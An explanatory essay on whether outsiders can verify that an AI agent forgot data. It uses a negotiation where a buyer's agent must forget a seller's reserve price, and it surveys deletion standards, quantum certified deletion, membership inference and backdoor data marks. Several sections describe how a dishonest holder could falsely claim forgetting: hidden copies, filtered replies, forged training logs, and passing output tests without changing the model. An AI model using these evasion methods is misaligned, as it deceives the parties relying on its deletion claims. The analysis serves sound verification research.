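# Can one AI agent verify that another has forgotten something?

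## What forgetting means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads instructions, calls tools such as search engines and databases, and acts for a person or a company, sometimes over weeks. Agents receive information from users, documents and other agents, some of it on the condition that they forget it after use. Cryptographers, lawyers and machine-learning researchers all have an interest in whether an outsider can check that an agent has done so, but they do not all mean the same thing by forgetting.

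Suppose a company's agent is selling a used milling machine for $50,000. During talks with a buyer's agent, it reveals the lowest price it may accept, $41,000, on condition that the buyer's agent forgets the figure if the deal fails. The deal fails, and the buyer's agent sends a last message saying that it has forgotten the price. If that is false, the buyer can come back next month knowing how low the seller will go. The buyer's agent and the company that runs it are together the *holder*, the party that has to forget. The seller's agent is the *checker*, the party that wants evidence of the forgetting.

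### Where the price can sit

During the talks, the price is in the *context window*, the text that the model reads each time it produces a reply. Reading does not change the model, so once the message drops out of the window, the model itself has no record of it. But the server also keeps a *key-value cache*, the intermediate numbers that the model computed from the opening text, to avoid processing that text again at every turn. Those numbers depend on the price too. OpenAI may keep encrypted cache data from its programming interface (API) on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours. Anthropic holds its cache in memory for a set lifetime and deletes it promptly afterwards, according to its *API and data retention*.

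The messages are usually stored as well. OpenAI keeps API conversations until the customer deletes them, and Anthropic does not automatically delete the transcripts of its managed agents.

An agent also writes notes for its own later use. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a step in which an agent picks out whatever may be useful later, instead of storing the whole history word for word, and a further step that merges the result with older entries. The result is a *derived memory*, which might be the line "won't go under 41k" in a supplier profile. Deleting the original message does not delete that line. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, reports leaks even after complete deletion. A plan can also reflect the price without stating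 it ("open at $40,000 in March"). *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes pending plans among the places to clean, and *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds task lists, audit records and state that several agents share.

An agent may keep a search index of *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, to find its memories. An index entry can remain after the passage is deleted.

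Logs and backups exist for reasons unrelated to the sale, such as catching abuse or recovering from a crash. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if it flags the session for misuse, even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. Backups are a worse problem because they can restore the price after every live copy is gone. For this reason, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes "restorative" state in what a removal has to reach.

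The holder may also have sent copies to others. If the buyer's agent sent the figure to an outside valuation tool, the tool's owner now has a copy, subject to the owner's retention policy. Xu and colleagues distinguish all the places a removal request covers from the smaller set the operator can change and inspect. They do not accept an outside party's acknowledgement as proof of removal.

The last place is the *weights*, the numbers inside a trained model that encode what it learned. The price gets there only if somebody trains a model on the conversation. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. Consumer products often work differently. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that when a user switches training off, earlier data stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way.

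### Three different claims

"I have forgotten your price" could mean any of three things. *Non-retention* is a promise not to store the price beyond the task. *Deletion* means that the holder stored the price and has since removed the records. *Unlearning* means that someone changed a trained model so that the price no longer affects it.

Non-retention suits the sale best, because the buyer's agent needs the price for an hour and has no claim on it afterwards. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it gone. They argue for the same separation between using a fact and remembering it. The closest consumer feature is the temporary chat, but the user must choose it before saying anything, and the provider may still store the text. OpenAI may keep a safety copy for up to 30 days, according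 to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. "Zero data retention" for businesses also has exceptions. Anthropic defines it as storing no customer data after the API returns its response, except where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse.

Deletion can also mean different things. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from their view at once, but OpenAI allows itself 30 days to remove it from its systems, unless it is legally required to keep the data or has de-identified it.

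| Where the price may sit | Non-retention | Deletion | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window and cache | Present during the task only | Yes, on reset or expiry | No |
| Saved messages | Yes | Yes | No |
| Derived memories and plans | Yes | Only if the holder traces them | No |
| Search indexes | Yes | Only if the holder purges or rebuilds them | No |
| Logs and backups | Yes, apart from stated exceptions | Often after a delay | No |
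| Copies sent to others | Only if the holder sent none | Only if the recipients cooperate | No |
| Weights | Yes, since no training may follow | No | Yes |

The last two columns hardly overlap, so a claim to have forgotten the price can be true of one place while the price remains in another. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) models an agent as having three routes to an answer (the model, the memory store and its tools), and changing the weights closes only the first. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) tested a method that cleans both weights and memory. Scores on a privacy test got noticeably worse when the experimenters switched off the memory half.

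A fourth method, which can be mistaken for forgetting, is for the buyer's company to instruct its agent never to mention the price. Xu and colleagues call this behavioural suppression. It blocks the output but doesn't remove the information, which may be recoverable. The agent can also still use the information, for example by bidding $41,000.

### The never-exposed standard

Most of the technical literature defines forgetting by some version of the same standard. The holder has forgotten the price if its agent, after deletion, is statistically indistinguishable from a *never-exposed control*, an otherwise identical agent that never received the price.

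*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines forgetting for companies that hold personal data, under the motto "leave no trace". It compares a real world, in which a user hands over data and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world, in which the same user stays silent throughout. The company complies if the joint probability distribution of its memory after the deletion and everything it communicated to third parties is the same, or very nearly the same, in both worlds. Erasing a file may not meet this standard, because if the company stores files side by side, the gap can reveal that a file was there and perhaps how large it was.

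For trained models, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, put numbers on "very nearly". Write *R* for the agent after removal and *C* for the never-exposed control. For every set *T* of possible outcomes, both of these must hold:

$$P(R \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(C \in T) + \delta$$

$$P(C \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(R \in T) + \delta$$

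In the original definition, the outcomes are trained models. For an agent, *T* can cover anything the agent might later store, write or do. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0 they match, and at ε = 0.1 one may be up to about 1.105 times the other. The number δ (delta) is roughly an upper bound on the probability that the ε limit fails.

Suppose the control would end the next round of talks with a bid between $41,000 and $41,500 in 10% of runs, because that is a sensible price for such a machine. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the agent that deleted the price may do so in at most about 12% of runs. With ε = 1, the limit rises to about 28%, which a seller could reasonably object to. For an outcome the control almost never produces, such as naming $41,000 as this seller's secret minimum, the first term is close to zero and δ alone sets the limit, so δ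 = 0.01 still permits an outright leak in one run out of a hundred.

The second inequality is needed because an agent can easily satisfy the first by avoiding every bid near $41,000. Anyone who noticed that gap in its bids could work out the price. Such an agent fails the second inequality because the control does make bids near $41,000.

Being numerically close to the control is also too weak a test. Guo and colleagues show this with a simple model that gives a feature a non-zero weight only if it was trained on the single example containing that feature. Even a tiny non-zero weight therefore reveals that the example was in the training data.

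A running agent's history can be replayed, which is an advantage over a trained model. Yao and colleagues define the control as a twin that received every observation except the target, here a price. The two histories are the same until the price arrives, so the earlier steps don't need to be recomputed. Everything the agent computed afterwards may depend on the price, and the holder must compute it again without it. If the price arrived at step 12 of a 40-step session, the holder must recompute steps 12 to 40, a total of 29 steps. This reproduces the twin exactly if the model's output is deterministic and nothing irreversible, such as sending an email, happened after step 12. If the output is random, Yao and colleagues instead require the distributions of the two agents' future behaviour to lie within a distance ε of each other.

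A holder can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A company that seals the price in an archive and never opens it may behave exactly like the twin, and so meet a standard based only on behaviour. It fails Garg and colleagues' standard, which also covers the contents of its memory. The stricter standard seems right for the seller, because the company could still open the archive later.

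It can be too strict in another way. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022) points out that a single bit of information reaching the outside world is enough to distinguish the real world from the ideal one, which rules out any service that reveals some user data as part of its job. If the buyer's agent had asked a bank whether it would lend $41,000, the holder would fail even if no data remained on its own disks. Garg and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and sketched a variant for holders that share data but make reasonable efforts to pass on deletion requests.

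### Two ways for a check to go wrong

The checker can accept a false claim, leaving the seller's agent to believe the price is gone when it is still there. It can also reject a true claim and refuse to deal with a buyer that kept its promise. Either error rate is nearly worthless without the other, because a checker that rejects every claim never accepts a false one.

A formatting mismatch can cause a false acceptance. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a secret, deleted the source record, and then asked for the secret. The original prompt told the model to put its answer inside a nested field, but the scoring program read only the top level. A reply could therefore contain the complete secret and still count as a failed recovery. One safeguard is to put the same questions to a copy that is supposed to remember, as *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026)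 does with its paired dialogues. If that copy doesn't reveal the secret either, the other copy's failure to reveal it is not evidence that it has forgotten.

A test can falsely reject an agent that deleted a secret if the agent guesses the secret or learns it from another source. A buyer's agent might estimate the $41,000 figure from public auction results, or hear it from the seller's broker. To correct for guesses, Saleh and colleagues run every test on both the agent that deleted the secret and the never-exposed control, then subtract the control's recovery rate from the agent's. Correcting for what the broker revealed is harder, because the control must have heard it from the broker too.

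The formula above links the two errors. If a test raises the alarm on 5% of never-exposed agents, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 it can raise the alarm on at most about 6.5% of agents that meet the standard, whatever the test consists of. The standard therefore limits false alarms against a holder that really forgot, but it doesn't limit false acceptances, which depend on how well the test detects a price that is still there. Passing a test also can't prove that an agent meets the standard, because the standard covers every possible outcome and a test checks only a few.

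### Careless holders and dishonest ones

How useful a check is depends on whether the holder is careless or dishonest. A careless holder means to forget the price but misses a copy, for example because it overlooks the supplier profile or doesn't rebuild the index. A dishonest holder keeps the price on purpose and makes sure it still passes the check.

Garg and colleagues consider only honest data holders. They ask how a company that wants to comply can know whether its own procedures work. Part of their answer is that the company must also be diligent, tracking from the start where each user's data goes. They don't address how a company could convince an outsider, noting that a malicious one could always make a secret copy.

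The same check can catch a careless holder and miss a dishonest one. Suppose the seller's agent asks the buyer's agent about the price in a hundred different wordings. If a careless holder left the figure in a summary, one of those questions may well bring it out. A dishonest holder can filter the number from every reply, or send the questions to a fresh copy of the agent that never took part in the talks. A deletion log may likewise show the record a careless holder missed, but a dishonest holder can falsify the log. In machine unlearning, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* that providers can show only the favourable results, and that some existing verification methods can be manipulated into confirming unlearning that never took place. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of which program it is running, is one attempt to deal with dishonest holders.

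An AI agent can be honest about what it has forgotten even when the company that runs it is dishonest. The buyer's agent can see its context window and whatever its memory tool returns, but ordinarily not the server's cache, the abuse logs or last night's backup. When it reports that it has forgotten the price, it may be accurately describing everything it can access, while the company still has the figure on file.

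## The view that forgetting cannot be verified from outside

The seller's agent never sees the buyer's disks. It knows about them only from messages that the buyer's company chooses to send, and sceptics hold that no such message can show that the price is gone. They make three arguments, about copying, about proving that something doesn't exist, and about the weights of trained models. The arguments rest on different premises, so an answer to one may not answer the others.

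### A copy leaves no trace

Suppose the buyer's company writes the price to a second disk before deleting the original. Copying doesn't alter the original, so the first disk looks just as it would if no copy existed. The company then deletes the record as an honest company would, and sends the same log and the same confirmation. Set out in steps:

1. The price is ordinary digital data, which the holder can copy without changing it.
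2. The holder has spare storage that the checker can't account for.
3. The checker sees only what the holder sends.
4. Therefore a holder with a hidden copy can send exactly what an honest holder would send, and no test of those messages can tell the two apart.

A checker that accepts 95% of honest holders therefore also accepts 95% of holders that kept a copy and imitate them. Making the checker stricter raises the rejection rate equally for both groups. A digital signature on the confirmation doesn't help, because a holder that kept a copy can sign too.

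Cryptographers treat this view as settled. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encrypted data to a locked safe. Someone who returns a safe without ever having had the key has clearly given up the contents, but someone who returns digital data can keep an identical copy. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) states that a deletion certificate for ordinary data can show at most that the recipient deleted one copy.

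Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, use game theory and meet the same obstacle. They show why credible forgetting would be valuable. For example, a seller could let a buyer inspect a secret before paying if the seller knew that a buyer who declined would forget it. But Schlegel and Sun accept that software agents could keep hidden copies unless some technology prevents it.

The copying argument applies only to a dishonest holder, not to a careless one.

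### Proving a negative

An honest agent also has trouble proving that it has forgotten something. The buyer's agent can prove that it still has the price by stating it. To prove that it no longer has the price, it would have to show that no copy remains anywhere the price could be stored. Checking more disks and finding no copy makes the claim more likely but can't prove it, because a single copy elsewhere would refute it.

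*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the same asymmetry between states. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a lot of evidence to show that it lacks one. It can give a credible account of what a known research team is doing, but showing that no other team exists is much harder.

The reasoning is short:

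1. "I no longer have it" covers every place where a copy could be.
2. The checker has no complete list of those places, or can't search them all.
3. Therefore the price may still be somewhere the checker hasn't looked.

Some negatives can be proved. Anyone can establish that a room contains no milling machine by looking round it. The difficulty comes from the second premise, and Harack and colleagues list three ways inspectors work around it. Inspectors ask for declarations, which give them a limited set of sites and activities to check. They look for omissions and inconsistencies in those declarations. They also count scarce inputs. If inspectors can account for 95% of a country's AI chips, at most 5% of those chips can be doing forbidden work, although a secret chip factory would make this calculation wrong.

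Declarations and searches for omissions carry over reasonably well to the sale, since the buyer's company could list its databases, indexes and backups, and an inspector could look for any it left out. Counting inputs carries over badly because a large training run needs many chips for a long time, whereas the number 41,000 fits in two bytes. An inspector who accounted for all but one millionth of a one-terabyte disk would leave a megabyte unexplained, enough for half a million copies of the price.

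A complete search would also expose everything else on the disks. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They cite it as one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, since inspectors might have learned the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms. A buyer has much the same reason to turn away a seller's agent that asks to read all the buyer's files.

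Harack and colleagues think that a few years of serious work could make rules on computation in data centres verifiable. But their optimism depends on the activity being large, and remembering a price is a tiny activity.

### The same weights from different data

If the buyer's company has trained a model on the talks, the checker might ask to inspect the model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even the complete weights would not show whether the company has removed the seller's record.

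Their argument depends on how neural networks learn. In the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, the training program takes a small batch of examples, calculates for each one how the weights should change to reduce the error, and applies the average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i$$

Here *w* stands for the weights, *b* for the number of examples in the batch, *g* for the change each example contributes (its gradient), and η for the step size. The individual gradients affect the weights only through their average. For example, a model with a single weight might train on a batch of three examples, one of them the seller's record, with gradients of 2, 4 and 6. Another batch, without the record, might have gradients of 3, 4 and 5. Both average 4, so both move the weight to the same place.

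A dishonest company can fake a training log. Suppose the checker demands a log that lists the weights after each step and the batch that produced them. The checker recomputes each step and accepts it if the result is within a set tolerance of the logged weights, since different hardware rounds numbers differently. The company keeps the logged weights but replaces every batch that contained the seller's record with another that gives nearly the same average gradient. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. The forged log shows a training run that produces the same model without using the record.

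Large batches make forging easier because the averages of large random samples lie close together. If σ² is the total variance of the update from a single example, the probability that a batch's update lies ε or more from the mean is at most σ²/(bε²). Two independent batches therefore give updates within 2ε of each other with a probability of at least

$$\left(1-\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}\right)^2$$

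With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 81% for batches of 1,000 examples and 98% for batches of 10,000. Thudi and colleagues also prove that a company that can choose any batch size and has unlimited data can defeat any tolerance above zero. It can enlarge almost any dataset into one that it can forge using an entirely separate dataset.

They also tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Their program drew random batches that left out a chosen image, then kept the batch whose update came closest to the original update. With batches of 1,000, the error was about one millionth. When the program could draw from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below one ten-thousandth.

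The argument comes down to this:

1. Different datasets can produce the same weights, within the tolerance that a checker has to allow.
2. The checker sees the weights, and perhaps a log that the company wrote, but did not observe the training.
3. Therefore the evidence fits a history in which the company removed the record and one in which it didn't.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be defined only for a procedure, so a company can at most show that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' standard, which compares the probabilities of outcomes over many runs. Each run produces one model, and nobody can tell from that model alone how likely the procedure was to produce it.

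Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, describe a procedure that does guarantee removal. The fitted part of their image classifiers depends on the training data only through certain sums. To delete a record, the program subtracts the record's share from those sums, solves the equations again, and rechecks the few later choices that the change could flip. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining up to rounding error. With hand-designed image features, the guarantee covered every weight, but accuracy on a standard ten-class benchmark was only 49%. Using features from a ready-made network raised accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee no longer covered the data used to train that network.

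*Forgetting by Rewriting* also proves that a model's answers can't establish that the data are gone. For any model, someone can build a second one that gives identical answers to every input but keeps everything the original model had extracted from the data in a hidden layer whose weights to the output are zero. The paper therefore reaches much the same conclusion as Thudi and colleagues, that the proof has to come from how the company computed the model. An outsider would still need to know that the company did the subtraction and didn't keep the old sums.

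### How far the weights argument reaches

Later work has made forging look much less practical. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) recomputed training steps for several types of network to measure how much rounding noise a genuine log contains. Existing forgeries often left errors several orders of magnitude larger, which a checker would catch if it set its tolerance at the level of the noise. In earlier work that Suliman and colleagues discuss, Baluta and colleagues argued that there should be no error at all on the original hardware and software, and that the known attacks can't meet this stricter standard.

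Perfect forgeries may exist in theory. Suliman and colleagues found that infinitely many batches can share a gradient if the examples can contain any numbers. They conjecture that finding such a batch made of valid examples, such as images with pixel values from 0 to 255, may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

None of this refutes the theorem, which assumes that the company has unlimited data and can use batches of any size. But it does mean that the errors of about a millionth in the digit experiment were less impressive than they looked. Thudi and colleagues did not claim that their attack would beat every checking scheme, and they expected an arms race between forgers and checkers.

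Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how rare the substitutes are. They proved, under fairly mild conditions, that the volume of data points whose gradient matches a target to within ε shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where *d* is the number of values in a data point and *r* is, roughly, the number of directions in which a change to the data barely affects the gradient. If *d* − *r* is 20, a tolerance ten times tighter cuts the bound by a factor of ten billion. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would need odd-looking data, which a statistical test could pick out. The inference is less secure than the theorem. The forger in the digit experiment used ordinary images from the same collection and relied on trying many combinations, so the size of the error seems a better giveaway than the look of the data.

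All these defences require the company to hand over a full training log. The customer of a commercial AI service gets neither the log nor the weights, and Xue and colleagues note that most such services run on the provider's servers, where customers cannot observe them. The sceptic is therefore right that such a customer cannot verify forgetting. Even a genuine log covers only the model whose training it records, and the company may have kept the old model.

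### Which premise each rival view denies

Most replies to the sceptic accept the logic and reject a premise.

| Rival view | Premise it rejects | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting memory | Unlimited memory | The checker's data fill the device, leaving no room for the price |
| Sealed hardware | An unobserved process | The chip signs a statement of which program it is running |
| Cryptographic proof | An unobserved process | The holder proves that it ran the agreed computation |
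| Cryptographic erasure | Freely copyable information, in part | Copies of encrypted data are useless without the key, though a holder may copy the key too |
| Audits and law | An unobserved process, in part | Inspectors can enter, and penalties make cheating risky |
| Quantum certified deletion | Freely copyable information | Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state |

Those who think tests are enough usually reject none of the three. They assume the holder is careless rather than dishonest, because a dishonest holder can fake the results. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports attacks that passed several output tests without changing the model.

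Supporters of audits and law can also reply that a checker doesn't need certainty. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US secretary of state, who told Congress in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He was defending a missile treaty whose layers of inspection he considered good enough. Good enough may well be the right standard for a seller with $9,000 of bargaining room at stake.

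### The quantum exception

Quantum mechanics offers the most direct way round the copying argument, because no process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam used this to design encryption with *certified deletion*. The recipient holds a message encrypted partly in quantum states, and can later prove deletion by sending back an ordinary string of bits. If the proof is valid, the recipient can no longer read the message, even with the key.

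A single qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, shows why. A photon's polarisation, for example, can encode a bit in two ways. The upright encoding uses vertical for 0 and horizontal for 1, and the diagonal encoding uses one diagonal for 0 and the other for 1. Measuring the photon in the encoding that was used returns the bit, while measuring it in the other encoding returns 0 or 1 with equal probability and leaves the photon polarised in the direction matching the result.

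Suppose the sender stores a secret bit upright in a photon, and the recipient proves deletion by measuring the photon diagonally. The result is random, whether the secret was 0 or 1. The measurement leaves the photon diagonal, so a later upright measurement also gives a random result. Neither the photon nor the recipient's result then contains any information about the secret.

But the sender can't check a random result, so the sender mixes in photons that carry known bits encoded diagonally, without revealing which they are. An honest recipient measures every photon diagonally and gets all these check bits right. A recipient who measures upright to save the secret gets each check bit right only half the time, and would pass 20 checks about once in a million attempts. The full scheme tolerates some errors from noisy equipment, and scrambles the secret bits together so that knowing a few of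 them is useless.

In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the recipient gets the key only after the deletion. The key shows which photons carry the secret, so a recipient who already had it could measure those upright and the check photons diagonally, and send a perfect certificate despite having read the secret.

That requirement rules the scheme out for the milling machine. The buyer's agent has to read the $41,000 figure to use it in the talks. Once it has, the price is ordinary text in a context window, and the company can copy it. Certified deletion suits information that someone holds but hasn't opened. Broadbent and Islam give the example of a borrower who sends the lender an encrypted cheque and schedules the key to arrive on the due date. If the lender recalls the loan early, it first proves that it has deleted the cheque.

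Later schemes require less of the sender, who originally had to prepare and send quantum states. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extended the idea to public-key encryption and to ordinary communication channels. Kalai and Raizes (2026), in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, describe a scheme in which a sender with an ordinary computer can upload data to a quantum server, and anyone can check the deletion certificate. The sender can also retrieve the data and erase them from the server in the same exchange. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the ordinary messages that set up the quantum state determine it, and nobody can certify that those messages have been deleted. Security therefore depends on a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers, whereas Broadbent and Islam's original scheme needs no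 such assumption.

Some information about the deleted data may also remain after a valid certificate is issued. In *How to Delete Without a Trace*, Çakan, Goyal and Raizes (2024) point out that in earlier schemes for deletable digital signatures, a user who deletes a signature can keep irrefutable evidence that the signer signed the message. They propose a stricter requirement, *certified deniability*, under which the user can keep only what they could have learned without ever receiving the signature. This is close to the never-exposed standard.

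Kalai and Raizes's method covers homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it. In principle, a quantum server could compare the encrypted price with the buyer's budget without reading the price, and then certify deletion. But the result of the comparison is also encrypted. If somebody decrypts it for the buyer's agent, the agent learns something about the price in ordinary text, and no quantum certificate covers what it has learned.

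## The view that testing the model is enough

Advocates of testing think that sending a model inputs and examining its outputs is often enough. Almost any customer can do this, while few companies can offer a quantum deletion certificate and few will give a customer their training logs. If a seller's data went into a buyer's model, they argue, what matters in practice is whether the data still affect the model's behavior, and the seller can measure that without relying on the buyer's word.

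*Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats the problem as software quality assurance. After a deletion request, someone has to check whether the new version of the model still relies on the data, much as a programmer checks that a bug fix worked. A usable test has to cover indirect routes, because a model that no longer responds to a customer's name may still respond to the customer's postcode. When a model fails, the test should show which route remains so that engineers can remove it. The test also has to use few enough resources to run on every batch of deletions, and it has to work through an ordinary service interface, since outsiders often have no other access to the model.

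Such tests examine only the weights. Checking whether an agent has forgotten a price stored in a supplier profile requires testing the agent's memory. Another problem is that knowledge a language model seems to have lost can sometimes be recovered.

### Was the record in the training data?

The standard test is *membership inference*, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It works because models usually fit the examples they trained on better than new ones. For a language model, the checker can measure the fit by the *loss*:

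$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log P(x_m \mid x_1,\dots,x_{m-1})$$

Here *x* is a text of *M* words or word fragments, and *P* is the probability the model assigned to each one given those before it. The loss is low when the model predicts the text well. If the buyer's company trained a model on the talks, that training probably lowered the model's loss on the sentence "the lowest we can accept is $41,000." The simplest test counts any record with a loss below a fixed threshold as a training record.

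A fixed threshold can't separate memorised text from text that is easy anyway. "Payment is due within 30 days" has a low loss in almost any model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, proposed a test based on a likelihood ratio. The checker trains a set of reference models, some with the record and some without it, and records the losses in each group. It then calculates

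$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{observed loss} \mid \text{record in the training data})}{P(\text{observed loss} \mid \text{record not in the training data})}$$

If Λ is 50, the observed loss is 50 times as likely for a model that trained on the record.

Carlini and colleagues also objected to the way researchers scored these tests. Suppose a test is right about 60% of records, half of which were in the training data. It might do slightly better than a coin toss on every record, or it might classify a fifth of them with certainty and guess the rest. Only the second kind of test could support an accusation against a company. They recommended counting how many training records a test finds while wrongly flagging at most one in a thousand of the records that weren't in the training data. Most earlier tests did badly on this measure, and theirs was ten times as powerful as those tests.

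Results for language models are weaker. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied the likelihood-ratio test to models with up to a billion weights, which is small by current standards. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and the test stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

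According to Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, a test with a respectable AUC can still produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 candidate records were in the training data, a test that flags 70% of those and 30% of the others produces 7 correct alarms and 297 false ones. The seller is in a better position because it may already know that its record was in the old model and only need to find out whether the record is gone. But a test that wrongly flags 30% of honest holders is still a poor basis for an accusation.

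The checker also usually can't train the reference models. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes the most realistic case as one where an auditor has a single deployed model and no means of training others. Without reference models, the auditor doesn't know what loss the record would have had in a model that never saw it.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* that this gap makes it impossible to establish the false-alarm rate for commercial models. One common substitute is to test the model on text written after its training ended, which it can't have seen. But newer text mentions newer events, so a difference in loss may reflect the dates rather than the training. Another is to compare a published article with its unpublished drafts. That fails too, because the model may have trained on other people's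 quotations from the published version.

Their remedy is to have the data owner add something random in advance. Suppose the seller's agent draws a reference number at random from 1,000 possibilities and includes it in its messages. After the deletion, the checker measures the model's loss on all 1,000 numbers and raises the alarm only if the real one has the lowest. A model that never trained on the number has no reason to favour it over the other 999. In general, if the alarm sounds when the real number is among the *k* lowest of *N*,

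$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{k}{N}$$

which here is 0.1%, and the checker needs no reference models to know it. The bound does depend on the number being unavailable to the model from any other source. It also says nothing about missed records. A model may have trained on the messages and still put the real number in 300th place.

### Planting a stronger mark

A data owner can reduce the risk of a miss by planting something the model is much more likely to learn. *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) used a *backdoor*, a pattern that makes a model give a particular wrong answer whenever it appears in an input.

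Suppose the seller's company has also sent the buyer several hundred labelled photographs of machine tools, for training a model that recognises them. Before sending them, the seller changes four pixels in half of the photographs and labels all of those "lathe", whatever they show. A model trained on them learns to answer "lathe" whenever it sees the four pixels. After later asking the buyer to remove its data from the model, the seller adds the four pixels to new photographs of milling machines and drills, submits them, and counts how often the model answers "lathe". A high count suggests that the marked data are still affecting the model.

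In one experiment, Sommer and colleagues divided a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes among 500 simulated users. One user in twenty marked half of their images. The model gave the planted answer 95.67% of the time for users whose data it had trained on and 7.75% of the time for users whose data it hadn't, close to the 10% expected by chance. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 91.03% to 90.54%. The experimenters had left the "deleted" users' data out of training from the start, so the 7.75% is the result for perfect unlearning.

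On the same task, with 30 test images and a 0.1% limit on false accusations, ordinary membership inference missed undeleted data about 95% of the time. The planted marks made a miss almost impossible under the experiment's assumptions.

Marks also survived attempts to clean them out. The experimenters tried three published defences against backdoors, and the most effective cut the hit rate to 59%. They then simulated a holder that finds and discards a given share of the marked images before training:

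| Situation | Hit rate if the data remain | Hit rate if they are gone | Chance of missing undeleted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.7% | 7.8% | About 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Most effective of the three defences | 59.4% | 7.3% | 0.03% |
| Half of the marked images discarded | 80.6% | 7.8% | About 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 70% of the marked images discarded | 25.2% | 9.4% | 80% |

The last row shows how suddenly the method can fail. But the data owner can catch this in advance by testing the mark before asking for deletion. If the hit rate is already close to chance, the later test will be uninformative and the owner needs a different mark.

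A single seller doesn't need many photographs. In a test on 280,000 images of handwritten characters, one user with 50 marked images got a hit rate of 48%, which left a 3% chance of missing undeleted data after 30 queries. With 100 marked images, the chance was about four in a hundred million. Occasionally two users choose similar marks with the same false label, and one of them sees hits even though the company deleted that user's data. Sommer and colleagues suggest that users pool their results or plant several marks each.

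### Ten questions

Suppose the seller submits ten marked photographs. For each one, the model gives the planted answer with probability *p* = 0.9 if the data remain and *q* = 0.1 if they are gone. The seller can estimate *p* by trying the mark before the deletion request, and *q* by trying a different mark that the model has never seen. The seller rejects the buyer's claim if the model gives the planted answer five or more times.

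The seller wrongly accepts a false claim if the data remain but there are four hits or fewer. The number of hits follows a binomial distribution, so the probability is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{10}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{10-k} \approx 0.00015$$

or about 0.015%. It wrongly rejects a true claim if the data are gone but five or more hits occur by chance:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.0016$$

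or about 0.16%. Raising the threshold to six hits swaps the two figures, which would suit a seller more worried about making a false accusation. A partial clean-up of the marks hurts the test more. If it cuts *p* to 0.6, a holder that kept the data passes about 17% of the time at the original threshold, and the seller has to ask more questions to bring that down.

Both calculations treat the ten answers as independent, so the seller needs ten different photographs. If the model always gives the same reply to the same input, submitting one photograph ten times provides no more information than submitting it once.

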